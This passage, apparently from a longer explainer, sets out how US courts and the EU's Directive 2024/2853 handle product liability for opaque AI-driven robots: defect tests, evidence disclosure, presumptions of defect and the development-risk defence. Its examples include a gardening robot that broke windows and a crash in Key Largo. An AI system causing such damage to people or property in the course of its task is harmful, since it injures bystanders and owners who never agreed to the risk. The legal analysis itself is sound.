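In the United States, the victim has to prove a defect even though product liability is often called strict. The Florida court used two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as a gardening robot that breaks windows clearly is. Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The victim could propose a programmed limit that keeps the shears away from buildings,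 even though nobody can say which of the robot's parameters should have been different.

The European Union has made proof easier in Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove negligence. Several rules help her if the robot is opaque:

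- Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, or if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

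The directive's preamble gives having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty for a victim, which fits black box algorithms well. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm this causes. A European court would therefore be unlikely to accept the gardening robot's experiences as an excuse for its makers. A resident who owned the broken windows could claim, but a property company could not, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

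The directive would also treat a crash like the one in Key Largo differently. If a defect and a driver's carelessness together injure a bystander, the manufacturer owes her full compensation, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the driver. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce her compensation.

Manufacturers of opaque robots can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although individual countries may restrict this defence. Showing that nobody had noticed the defect isn't enough. Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training another program to look for one, and a court might expect a robot's manufacturer to have tried the same thing.
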